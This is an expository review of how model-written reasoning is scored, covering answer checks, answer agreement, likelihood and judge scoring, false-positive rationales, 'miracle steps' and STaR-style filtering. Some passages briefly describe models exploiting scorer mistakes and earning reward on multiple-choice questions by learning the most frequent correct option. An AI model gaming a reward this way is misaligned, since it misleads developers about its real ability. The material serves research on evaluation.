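# Scoring Model-Generated Reasoning: Ground-Truth Matching, Answer Agreement, Likelihood and Self-Evaluation

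## What a rationale score is meant to measure

Most current language models write out some working before they state an answer to a problem. This working is the rationale, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A rationale score is a number or verdict attached to it. The many methods for producing a score measure different things, often under the same name.

The question is the whole input, including any documents that come with the problem. The final answer is the conclusion the rationale leads to. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) calls the rationale and final answer together a solution. The known answer is the one the dataset records as correct. It usually is correct, but datasets contain mistakes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which correcting the answer key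 changed accuracy figures and even the ranking of models.

People use rationale scores to evaluate models, to choose among several attempts at a question, and to train models. Evaluations usually report accuracy, the share of final answers that match the known ones. Nwadike and colleagues argue that accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model can also reach an answer by recalling it from its training data or by associating words in the question with words in one of the options. Two models with the same accuracy can also produce rationales of different quality. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both solve 63.6% of a set of competition problems. A third model graded the rationales that each was most confident in, and the grades differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

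In selection, a model in use writes several solutions to a question, say sixteen, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In training, a developer either keeps high-scoring solutions as examples for the model to imitate or uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys learned scorers in all of these roles. For selection, the score only has to rank the solutions to one question correctly. Comparing models requires scores that mean the same thing across questions and models. Training is the most demanding use, because the model changes in whatever direction raises the score, including directions that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

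### Four rationales for one question

Take a small problem. Adult tickets cost $12 and children pay half; what do 2 adults and 4 children pay? The known answer is $48. Here are four rationales that a model might write:

- A: "Two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24. Four children pay 4 × 6 = 24. 24 + 24 = 48."
- B: "4 children at $12 is 48."
- C: "Two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24. Four children pay 4 × 6 = 24. 24 + 24 = 46."
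- D: "6 × 12 = 72."

B contains two errors that cancel out. It charges the children full price, which adds $24, and leaves out the adults, which removes $24. D charges everyone full price and has no offsetting error.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound line of reasoning | A (48) | C (46), a slip |
| Flawed line of reasoning | B (48), a false positive | D (72) |

A false positive is a solution with the correct final answer and an invalid rationale. A slip is an isolated error of execution in otherwise sound reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents the same grid and calls the upper right cell a "reasoning false negative", because checking only the answer rejects reasoning that was mostly right.

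Strictly, C is invalid too, because 24 + 24 is not 46. The rows above are sorted by the line of reasoning, disregarding an isolated slip, because a table built on strict validity would have an almost empty upper right cell. If every step of a rationale is correct and the final answer is simply the result of the last step, the answer cannot be wrong. Only copying mistakes after the end of the reasoning, and questions whose known answer is wrong, could fill that cell. Kawabata and Sugawara leave that cell out. Their test sets mix valid solutions, right answers with invalid rationales, and wrong answers with invalid rationales.

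Models can make errors that cancel out and still reach the correct answer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reproduces a model's solution to a problem about a woman reading a 210-page book, who was on page 60 an hour ago and is on page 90 now. The model subtracted 90 from 60 and got −30 pages for the past hour. It then dropped the minus sign without comment and divided the remaining 120 pages by 30, which gives the correct answer of 4 hours.

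Researchers decide partly by convention how flawed a rationale must be for its solution to count as a false positive. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for skipped steps, logical errors, conceptual errors and calculation errors, including those cancelled out by other errors. The annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Under a stricter rule, more of the same solutions would count as false positives, so rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable rules.

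### Groundedness, validity, coherence and utility

"Sound" and "flawed" are too coarse for most purposes. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria that researchers had applied to rationales and sorted them into four, each of which applies to a single step:

- Groundedness: the step is true to the question, including any documents supplied with it.
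- Validity: the step contains no error. In mathematics this means correct calculation; in factual reasoning it means that the step follows from earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them.
- Coherence: the earlier steps supply what this step presupposes.
- Utility: the step contributes to reaching the correct final answer.

A whole rationale is valid when every step is correct or follows from the question and the earlier steps.

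A reasoning step can fail one criterion without failing another. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference between groundedness and validity with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question includes a document that gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If instead the earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is invalid because it does not follow from those premises.

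A rationale is coherent when the reader can see where each step comes from. Without the children's step, rationale A reads "Two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24. 24 + 24 = 48." The last line is still valid, since anyone can deduce it from the question, but the rationale doesn't show where the second 24 comes from. Coherence is also the most subjective criterion to judge, because people disagree about which steps are too trivial to write down. The field's terminology adds confusion, because Wang and colleagues count a skipped step as a reason to call a solution a false positive, while under the four criteria the same omission is a failure of coherence, and the remaining steps can still be valid.

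A step can have either utility or validity without the other. "There are six people in the party" is a valid step in the ticket problem but does not bring the answer closer. B's only step is invalid, yet a model that reads it will very probably answer 48. The survey interprets utility in two ways. The first is progress along a reference solution. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four given numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a sequence that ends in 24. The second is the estimated probability of reaching the correct answer from the current step. This is easy to compute at scale because it requires a known answer but no worked solution. It is also the interpretation that gives B a high score.

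Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results to see whether an evaluator that does well on one criterion also does well on another. They found a strong link between validity and coherence but a weak one between validity and groundedness. Models trained to predict utility did markedly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on validity labels. Pathak and colleagues found a different pattern when one judge model graded the same rationales on four dimensions adapted from that survey. Grades for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. The very high correlations could mean that the three properties occur together in real rationales. They could also mean that the judge based all three grades on one overall assessment. This second explanation is hard to rule out because the judge was given the known answer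 before grading.

People have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) scores model responses on twelve attributes and tests which ones predict human voters' preferences. Correctness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors, and the paper defines plausibility as whether a rationale "sounds right" regardless of truth. Voters therefore reward persuasive errors as well as valid steps.

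### Whether the answer rests on the rationale

All four criteria concern the rationale's text, and none of them settles whether the model used that text to reach its answer. Dependence is the extent to which the answer changes when someone cuts the rationale short or alters it. A model might settle on 48 as soon as it has read the ticket question and only then write rationale A. The rationale would be grounded, valid and coherent, but the answer would not depend on it. Conversely, if a model writes "6 × 12 = 72" and answers 72 because of that line, its answer depends on an invalid rationale.

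Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, draw a related distinction between reasoning that drives the model's answer and reasoning from which an outside reader can recover that answer. A rationale can be easy to check but have no effect on the answer, or it can drive the answer but be too vague to follow. They found that training on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either property. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "necessity" for much the same idea as dependence, and calls a rationale that passes the test "load-bearing".

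Dependence is commonly called faithfulness, but the term can be misleading because it has more than one meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most authors use it for logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which combines groundedness and validity, while others use it for an accurate picture of the model's internal process. Nwadike and colleagues use the second meaning and treat faithfulness as a separate target from validity. In the study by Pathak and colleagues, a judge graded "faithfulness" by reading the finished text. That grade cannot show dependence, which only an intervention on the rationale can reveal.

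Even when a rationale is valid and the answer depends on it, it supports only a limited claim about how the model reasons. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that a good score for the steps of one solution does not establish that the model would revise its reasoning if the evidence changed.

### Whole rationales and single steps

A scorer can return one number for the whole rationale or one for each step, given the question and the steps before it. Liu and colleagues call trained scorers of the first kind outcome reward models and the second kind process reward models. The difference matters most in training. As *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, a single number for the whole attempt penalises correct steps in failed attempts and reinforces wrong steps in successful ones. If that number depends on the answer, C's two correct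 multiplications lose credit because of the addition that follows them, and B's bad step earns full credit.

Step scores locate the error, but they require decisions that whole-rationale scores avoid. Evaluators have to decide how to divide a rationale into steps and what each step's label means. Splitting at sentence breaks or blank lines is simple, but it produces steps of very different sizes for different models. Labels also vary, since some training sets label steps for correctness (validity) and others for the chance that the step leads to the right answer (utility).

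The step scores must then be combined into one score. Suppose a scorer gives C's three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 of being valid. The average is 0.68, which looks like a pass, but the geometric mean is 0.37 and the minimum is 0.05. Shukla and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the geometric mean and the minimum so that one fatal step sharply lowers the total, but they have not yet reported results for it.

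Long rationales create further problems for this scheme, because many recent models try an approach, notice that it fails, and go back. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that a wrong step still gets a low score for validity and utility when the model later corrects it, so a step scorer can penalize self-correction. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores are often the better of the two formats for selecting among attempts at multi-step problems, provided the step labels are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because noisy step scores give the model more to exploit.

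### Four families of scorer

Scoring methods also differ in where their evidence comes from. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, classify training rewards on this basis, and most ways of scoring a rationale fall into four families:

- Ground-truth matching compares the final answer with the known answer, or the rationale with a reference solution, a rubric or the rules of a proof checker. It needs that answer, solution or set of rules for every question.
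- Answer agreement scores a solution by how many of the model's other solutions to the same question reach the same final answer. It needs several samples and a way to tell when two answers are equivalent, but no known answer.
- Likelihood scoring computes the probability, or the logarithm of the probability, that the model gives the known answer after reading the question and the rationale. As Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, set it out, it needs a reference answer and access to token probabilities, and no separate program to verify answers.
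- Judging has a language model read the rationale and return a grade, a preference between two rationales or the place of the first error. It needs a judge capable of finding the errors, and in self-evaluation that judge is the model that wrote the rationale.

These families do not match the four criteria one to one. A check of the final answer gives A and B full marks and C and D none. Agreement always gives A and B the same score, because they share an answer. If the four rationales were the whole sample, that answer would appear in half of them, and C's and D's answers in a quarter each. Likelihood scoring takes the rationale as input, but it measures utility, so B can still score well because it ends in the right number. A scorer has to examine the steps themselves to tell A from B, as a judge does and a comparison with a worked solution can.

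## Why right answers come from flawed reasoning and wrong answers from slips

How much a correct answer reveals about the rationale behind it depends on how often a bad rationale ends in the same answer. Let s be the chance that an attempt at a question has a valid rationale and, with it, the right answer. Let g be the chance that any other attempt still ends in the right answer. Of all attempts, a share s is then right with a valid rationale, and a share (1 − s)g is right without one. Process accuracy is the share of correct-answer solutions whose rationale is valid, so it equals

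s / (s + (1 − s)g)

A model's process accuracy depends on the answer format, even if it always reasons validly on one attempt in five (s = 0.2). On a yes/no question where the other attempts are right half the time (g = 0.5), process accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. With five answer options and g = 0.2, it is 56%. With an integer answer from 0 to 999 and g = 0.001, it is 99.6%.

Process accuracy also depends on how difficult the question is. With g fixed at 0.2, it is 95% for a model that reasons validly on 80% of attempts, but only 9% for one that does so on 2% of attempts. Right answers are therefore least trustworthy on the questions a model almost never solves. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) recounts that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models noticed this in practice.

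### Inferring how often bad rationales get lucky

Given a model's accuracy and process accuracy, we can solve the formula for g. StrategyQA is a dataset of yes/no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, that require combining several facts. Kawabata and Sugawara found that 59% of a model's answers on it were right and that 19% of those had valid rationales, so s is 0.59 × 0.19, or 0.11. The remaining right answers make up 0.48 of all attempts, and attempts without a valid rationale make up 0.89. Dividing the first by the second gives a g of about 0.54, so when the model's reasoning failed, its answers were little better than guesses.

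The same calculation works for two other studies. Schumann and Riezler report both percentages for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets of multiple-choice mathematics problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that popularised written-out reasoning, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 correct solutions by Google's LaMDA 137B to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with free-form numerical answers. They found one or two that were right by luck (the main text gives two, the appendix one).

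| Dataset and model | Answer format | Right answers | Process accuracy | Inferred g | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes/no | 59% | 19% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| AQuA, Llama 3 1B | 5 options | 41.9% | 47.0% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| MATH, Llama 3 1B | 4 options | 45.1% | 45.7% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 1B | 6 options | 55.6% | 66.0% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K, LaMDA 137B | Free number | 14.3% | 96–98% | 0.003–0.007 | Near 0 |

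The Llama figures are approximate, because Schumann and Riezler measured accuracy on 2,000 questions and process accuracy on 200, and used a judge model to classify rationales as valid or invalid. Still, g is somewhat above the guessing rate in every multiple-choice row, as expected if some invalid rationales at least rule out bad options. Training can raise g further. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that a model can earn reward on multiple-choice questions by learning which option is most often correct in the training data.

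### Testing whether a model beats guessing

Schumann and Riezler test whether a model does better than guessing on an individual question. They start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a Beta(1, 1) distribution. They then sample G rationales, count the k that end in the right answer, and update the distribution to Beta(1 + k, 1 + G − k). A question with c options is "solvable" if the model's true success rate exceeds 1/c, and the probability of that is the area under the updated distribution above 1/c.

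With five options and 32 samples, blind guessing gets 6.4 right on average. By this definition, a model that gets 3 right has an 8% probability of being able to solve the question. The probability is 50% at 6 right and 95% at 10. More samples make this rise steeper.

The test of this idea used 32 rationales that Llama 3 models wrote for each question in AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems. The questions were grouped by how many of their rationales reached the right answer. Across the groups, the solvability curve closely follows the share of questions with at least one valid rationale.

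Part of that fit would appear under almost any theory, since a question with more right answers has more chances for at least one of them to have a valid rationale. The test also doesn't identify which right answers have sound reasoning. Suppose 12 of a model's 32 answers to a question are right, which gives an estimated solvability of 99%. If 7 of the 32 rationales are valid and one in five of the other 25 reach the right answer by luck, the 12 right answers consist of 7 valid solutions and 5 false positives. The solvability estimate is useful for identifying questions on which no right answer deserves much trust, but much less useful for separating valid from invalid solutions to a question the model can sometimes solve.

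### False positives where guessing is hopeless

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has integer answers from 0 to 999, so a blind-guessing rate of 0.001 would imply almost no false positives. But in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators read correct-answer solutions from two trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and judged 29 of 71 AIME solutions to be false positives. They judged 124 of 236 to be false positives on OlympiadBench, where answers include equations, intervals and functions. If the slip rate s is 0.2, the AIME result requires a guessing rate g of about 0.17, some 170 times the rate of blind guessing.

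Few invalid rationales are blind guesses, so blind guessing is the wrong benchmark here. Many contain most of a correct derivation, plus an error or gap that does not change the result. In others, the model seems to have the answer available without deriving it.

For a closer look, Mang and colleagues collected 680 solutions to 170 competition problems from a Qwen3-4B model trained with an outcome reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed reasoning had reached the right answer, and four annotators checked the solutions and revised the list. It has six types:

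| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution is x = 2, so no harm follows | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
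| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the largest-area case that the problem asks about is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

One of the solutions shows how a numerical coincidence can hide an error. A problem applies a three-step transformation to a point six times, gives the final position and asks for the starting point. The model confused single steps with whole transformations, so it undid the transformation only twice. But applying this transformation twice returns every point to its original position, so undoing it twice gives the same answer as undoing it six times.

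Types of error can also occur together. On a problem asking for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two wrong pairs and then produced the correct one without deriving it. It checked that pair only for n = 1, gave it as the only solution, and made a calculation error that did not affect the result.

Of the 131 cases in the table, 73 are failures to justify something true (neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions). Someone grading proofs would reject all 73, but someone checking only whether the model had a sensible route to the answer might accept many of them.

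### False positives in frontier models

Larger models make the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 challenge questions, gave leading models of September 2025 one attempt at each, and had human annotators mark the results. False positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. On a geometry question with four points on a line, every model overlooked the possible orders of the points.

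These percentages, from 14% to 48%, come from questions the researchers chose because their small model had answered them correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a valid rationale. Such questions are easy to answer correctly with unsound reasoning, so the percentages do not estimate how common false positives are in general. The o4-mini result is also less certain because the model's rationales were so terse that the annotators sometimes could not tell whether a step was wrong or missing.

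A newer study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), used questions that had not been selected for false positives. It collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The labels came from physicists and a debate between two language models, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

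Most of those errors were harmless. Eight occurred in an approach that the model abandoned or a step that it explicitly corrected, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors too small to change the requested answer. Only two undermined the argument. In one, the model had to determine whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. It correctly answered "down", but it reasoned from a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

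The two studies count nearly opposite things, so the drop from 29 in 71 to 24 in 154 does not show progress. Yeadon and colleagues count all false statements, including those the model later corrects, but not plausible claims that lack a proof. Mang and colleagues instructed their automatic checker to ignore self-corrected errors, while their taxonomy treats missing proofs as errors. The physics solutions have a process accuracy of 84% or 99%, depending on the rule.

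### Answers available without reasoning

Mang and colleagues investigated where the correct expression in a miracle step comes from, if not from the preceding lines, by making the model state an answer with no rationale. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as the text grows, to obtain the model's top 64 candidate answers. The known answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for other types of false positive.

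They consider memorisation a likely contributor. On this account, the model saw the question and answer during pretraining, retained the answer but not the derivation, and jumps to it when its own derivation stalls. They weigh it against three rival explanations:

- The problems might be simple enough to solve without writing anything down. Against this, they note that the model solves fewer than 20% of such competition problems in a single attempt even with a rationale. That is an average, however, and the problems with miracle steps could be among the easier ones.
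- The answers might be easy to guess. Sixty-four random picks from 0 to 999 would include the right one only 6.4% of the time, so chance alone cannot explain the results.
- The model might use features of the question to narrow the range. This is harder to dismiss. For one problem with the answer 540, nine of the thirteen candidates that the paper prints are multiples of 60. A model that could tell what sort of number to expect, without remembering the number, would produce such a list.

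The gap between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence. If it comes from the 21 miracle-step cases in the taxonomy, it is a difference of about four cases. Mang and colleagues themselves call the link with memorisation correlational.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) provides some support. It describes a search for "restoration errors", mistakes that a model later corrects without acknowledging them. The search found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training. A cleaner test would compare miracle-step rates on old problems and on problems written after the model's training cutoff.

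Recall can also replace reasoning when the question includes a document. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels whether each step is faithful to the supplied context, reports that 49.5% of rationales with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. This figure measures g directly, but for groundedness instead of validity. The paper illustrates two ways this can happen. The model may ignore the document and use a remembered fact that happens to match the known answer, or it may notice and correct its mistake.

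### How slips compound

A longer solution is more likely to contain a slip that affects the result. If a solution needs 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 95% per step, it is 36%. For a solution of 200 steps at 99% per step, it is 13%.

This calculation assumes that every step matters and that the model never repairs an error. Reasoning models now write far more than 20 steps and often answer correctly, so either their error rate per step is well under 1%, or many of their errors don't change the final answer. The harmless errors in the physics solutions suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

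Wei and colleagues provided an early count of how many wrong answers come from slips. They read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B to GSM8K problems and sorted them by the repair each one needed:

- In 8%, only a calculation was wrong. One solution set up 3 × 25 × 8 correctly for the thorns on some rose bushes and then gave 300 instead of 600.
- In 16%, the reasoning was right but a number was in the wrong place. A coach worked 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, and the model multiplied 15 by her hourly pay of 30.
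- In 22%, one step was missing. The model worked out that a second recipe had 40 instructions but did not add the 20 from the first.
- The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question.

The paper describes the first 46% as almost correct. If only miscalculations and misplaced numbers count as slips, the figure is 24%.

The shares are rough because they come from just fifty solutions. If 8% of wrong answers needed only a calculator, supplying one should have raised accuracy by about seven points. In the same paper, adding a Python calculator raised accuracy from 14.3% to a little over 17%. The 8% comes from four solutions, so a discrepancy of that size is not surprising.

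### Where the first error falls

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors occur in much longer rationales, written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, for competition mathematics problems. The researchers split each rationale at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, then marked a segment as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the correct answer. Over 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the rationale, and 43.5% of the wrong rationales contained exactly one invalid segment.

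Errors appear concentrated early partly because their position is measured as a fraction of the rationale's length. Wrong rationales run much longer than right ones, and most of the extra length comes after the error. For example, an error at segment 30 would fall at the halfway point if the rationale had ended at segment 60, as it normally would, but it falls at 20% if the model continues to segment 150.

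Other evidence does suggest that reasoning can go wrong early. *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark that lets researchers vary the length and noise of its problems, reports that the first error comes earlier when a problem requires more steps or includes more distracting facts. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests eight models on inferring explanations from evidence. Unresolved contradictions were more common in the wrong rationales from the first steps, before the model had committed to any explanation.

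The first error is also hard to locate. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a contradiction may become visible several steps after the mistake that caused it. Annotators who mark the visible contradiction will place the error too late, so the actual mistake may come even earlier than the data indicate. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement to 64%.

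### Errors that spread and errors that vanish

Once an error enters a rationale, later steps usually build on it. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which includes a hand classification of 601 rationales with wrong answers, reports that early errors typically carry through to the end. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had language models link each error to the earlier error that most likely caused it. These links form trees, each starting from one root error. In Qwen3-8B's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, the first attempt at an answer contained about seven trees with about seven errors each. Correcting a root error slowed the growth of errors, while correcting a later one left its cause in place to produce more.

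Dozens of errors per solution seems inconsistent with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that many wrong rationales have a single invalid segment. The two results involve different models, problems and definitions of an error. Annotators who check whether each step is true will count a false conclusion drawn logically from an earlier false premise as a new error, while annotators who check whether each step follows from the previous ones will count it as valid. This choice can change the number of errors by a large factor.

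Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try the problem again within the same rationale. Jiang and colleagues found that these later attempts rarely correct a wrong first answer. Their reported percentages exclude cases in which every attempt was right, but the share of wrong first solutions that were later corrected can still be calculated from them. Across five models and two datasets, that share was only about 1% to 8%.

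Sometimes, however, a model reaches the right answer without correcting an error in its written rationale. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false calculation such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the rationale and let the model continue. On GSM8K, three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error stayed in the rationale. In one example, the rationale concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The effect persisted on new problems that could not have been in the training data, so memory of the answers does not explain it.

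Silent repair is much rarer when the error is the model's own than when researchers insert it. At most 1.9% of ordinary rationales reached a wrong conclusion but were followed by a right answer, though most rationales had no error to repair. Among those that reached a wrong conclusion, the repair rate was at most about 11%, still far below the rate for inserted errors. This is plausibly because a model can easily do the sums that the researchers corrupted, whereas its own errors tend to occur on steps that are too hard for it. Experiments with inserted errors therefore overstate how often silent repair will mislead a scorer in practice.

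### What has changed since 2022

Models now rarely fail on the problems Wei and colleagues used. In tests by Phan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 96% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 14.3% for the far larger LaMDA in 2022. Researchers have moved to competition mathematics and expert-level science, where a wrong answer is less likely to come from a slip such as a missed addition.

Whether slips now cause a smaller share of wrong answers is unclear, because the newer studies do not sort errors by the repair they need. The 43.5% of wrong rationales with one invalid segment is not comparable to the 46% that were almost correct in 2022, because one invalid segment may be either a miscalculation or a wrong choice of method that undermines everything after it. Longer derivations also leave more room for harmless slips. When Mang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for fuller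 reasoning, its miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

Newer models also produce failures that another attempt can sometimes fix. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment before each error and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of the failed rationales, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. The model could solve the problem from that point in those cases, but its original attempt would get the same score of zero as one where it had no idea how to proceed.

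## Checking the final answer against the known answer

That zero comes from the most common scorer, a program that gives a solution 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The rationale gets the same score.

### From a written solution to a 1 or a 0

The check has four stages:

1. Extract the answer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use a typical rule: their program looks for an answer inside a LaTeX box, after four hash marks, or in a stock phrase of ordinary English.
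2. Normalise it. The program removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, currency signs and thousands separators, so that "$1,200" and "1200" match.
3. Test equivalence. The program compares the two strings, compares two numbers within a tolerance, or uses algebra software to decide whether two expressions are equal. Palandye and colleagues require the numbers to differ by less than 0.00001.
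4. Apply the result to the whole solution. An evaluator counts it towards accuracy. A developer keeps the solution as a training example or pays the result out as an outcome reward.

In the ticket problem, A and B get 1, while C and D get 0. These scores depend on the third stage. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepts numbers within 5% of the known answer, which is sensible for science problems in which people round differently. Under that rule C would also get 1, because 46 is 4.2% below 48.

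The "correct" solutions in a dataset are the ones that a particular program marked as correct. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers report the extraction rule, the checker's version, the filter and the known failures.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) used this check to turn a model's own rationales into training data. The researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, with about ten worked examples, and it wrote a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset. They discarded the rationales that led to wrong answers, trained the original GPT-J on the rest, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until accuracy stopped rising.

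A model trained with this method reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to answer directly, and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0%. The method doesn't require anyone to check the rationales. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that rationales leading to right answers are better, on average, than those leading to wrong ones. They acknowledge that tasks where lucky guesses are likely yield many poor rationales.

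The cycle adds no training data for questions the model never answers correctly. STaR addresses this with a step called rationalization. For each failed question, the researchers marked the correct option in the prompt and asked the model for a new rationale. If the rationale ended in the right answer, they deleted the hint and added the rationale to the training data as though the model had found it unaided.

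Zelikman and colleagues say that the hint lets the model reason backward, and they count this as an advantage because it makes a rationale easier to produce. But the hint also makes the filter nearly useless on the questions that the model has just failed. A model that has just read the answer can repeat it whatever rationale it writes, so g, the chance that an invalid rationale ends in the right answer, is close to 1. At g = 1, the filter discards nothing and the formula for process accuracy reduces to s, so the retained rationales are no better than the unfiltered ones.

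A model asked to justify 48 for the ticket problem could easily write rationale B, since 4 × 12 is an easy way to get from the numbers in the question to 48. Verbal questions leave even more room for this kind of justification. In one of STaR's example prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The example rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that grocery cart makes the most sense. The same two sentences would justify the option "fruit basket" if "fruit" replaced "grocery".

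A derivation found by working backward from the answer can still be valid. STaR's addition problems leave little room for sham reasoning, because the model has to write out every digit and carry in a fixed format. Rationalization sped up learning on that task. The risk of sham reasoning is greatest where the model can write a plausible sentence instead of a derivation.

Reinforcement learning later took over the same filter. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a policy gradient, the update that reinforcement learning uses to make rewarded outputs more likely:

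∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

Here x is the question, r is the rationale, ŷ is the model's answer and y is the known answer. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so solutions with wrong answers add nothing to the sum. Each remaining term raises the probability of the rationale and the answer together. An outcome reward has the same form.

### Invalid rationales that pass

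Wang and colleagues had human annotators read solutions that an automatic check had marked as right. The solutions were to 100 problems from MATH (high-school competition problems), all 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and 100 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They came from Llama 3 models and the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models. In the main comparisons, each model wrote 256 solutions per problem, a separate reward model picked the best, and the annotators judged that one.

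Qwen2.5-Math-72B's false-positive rate rose with the difficulty of the dataset. Specialisation mattered more than size. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. One Llama solution to an AIME problem consists almost entirely of headings and statements of intent ("derive a formula", "simplify the formula") and contains no calculation, yet it ends in the correct answer, 245.

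One Qwen solution shows the outcome irrelevance described earlier. It gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

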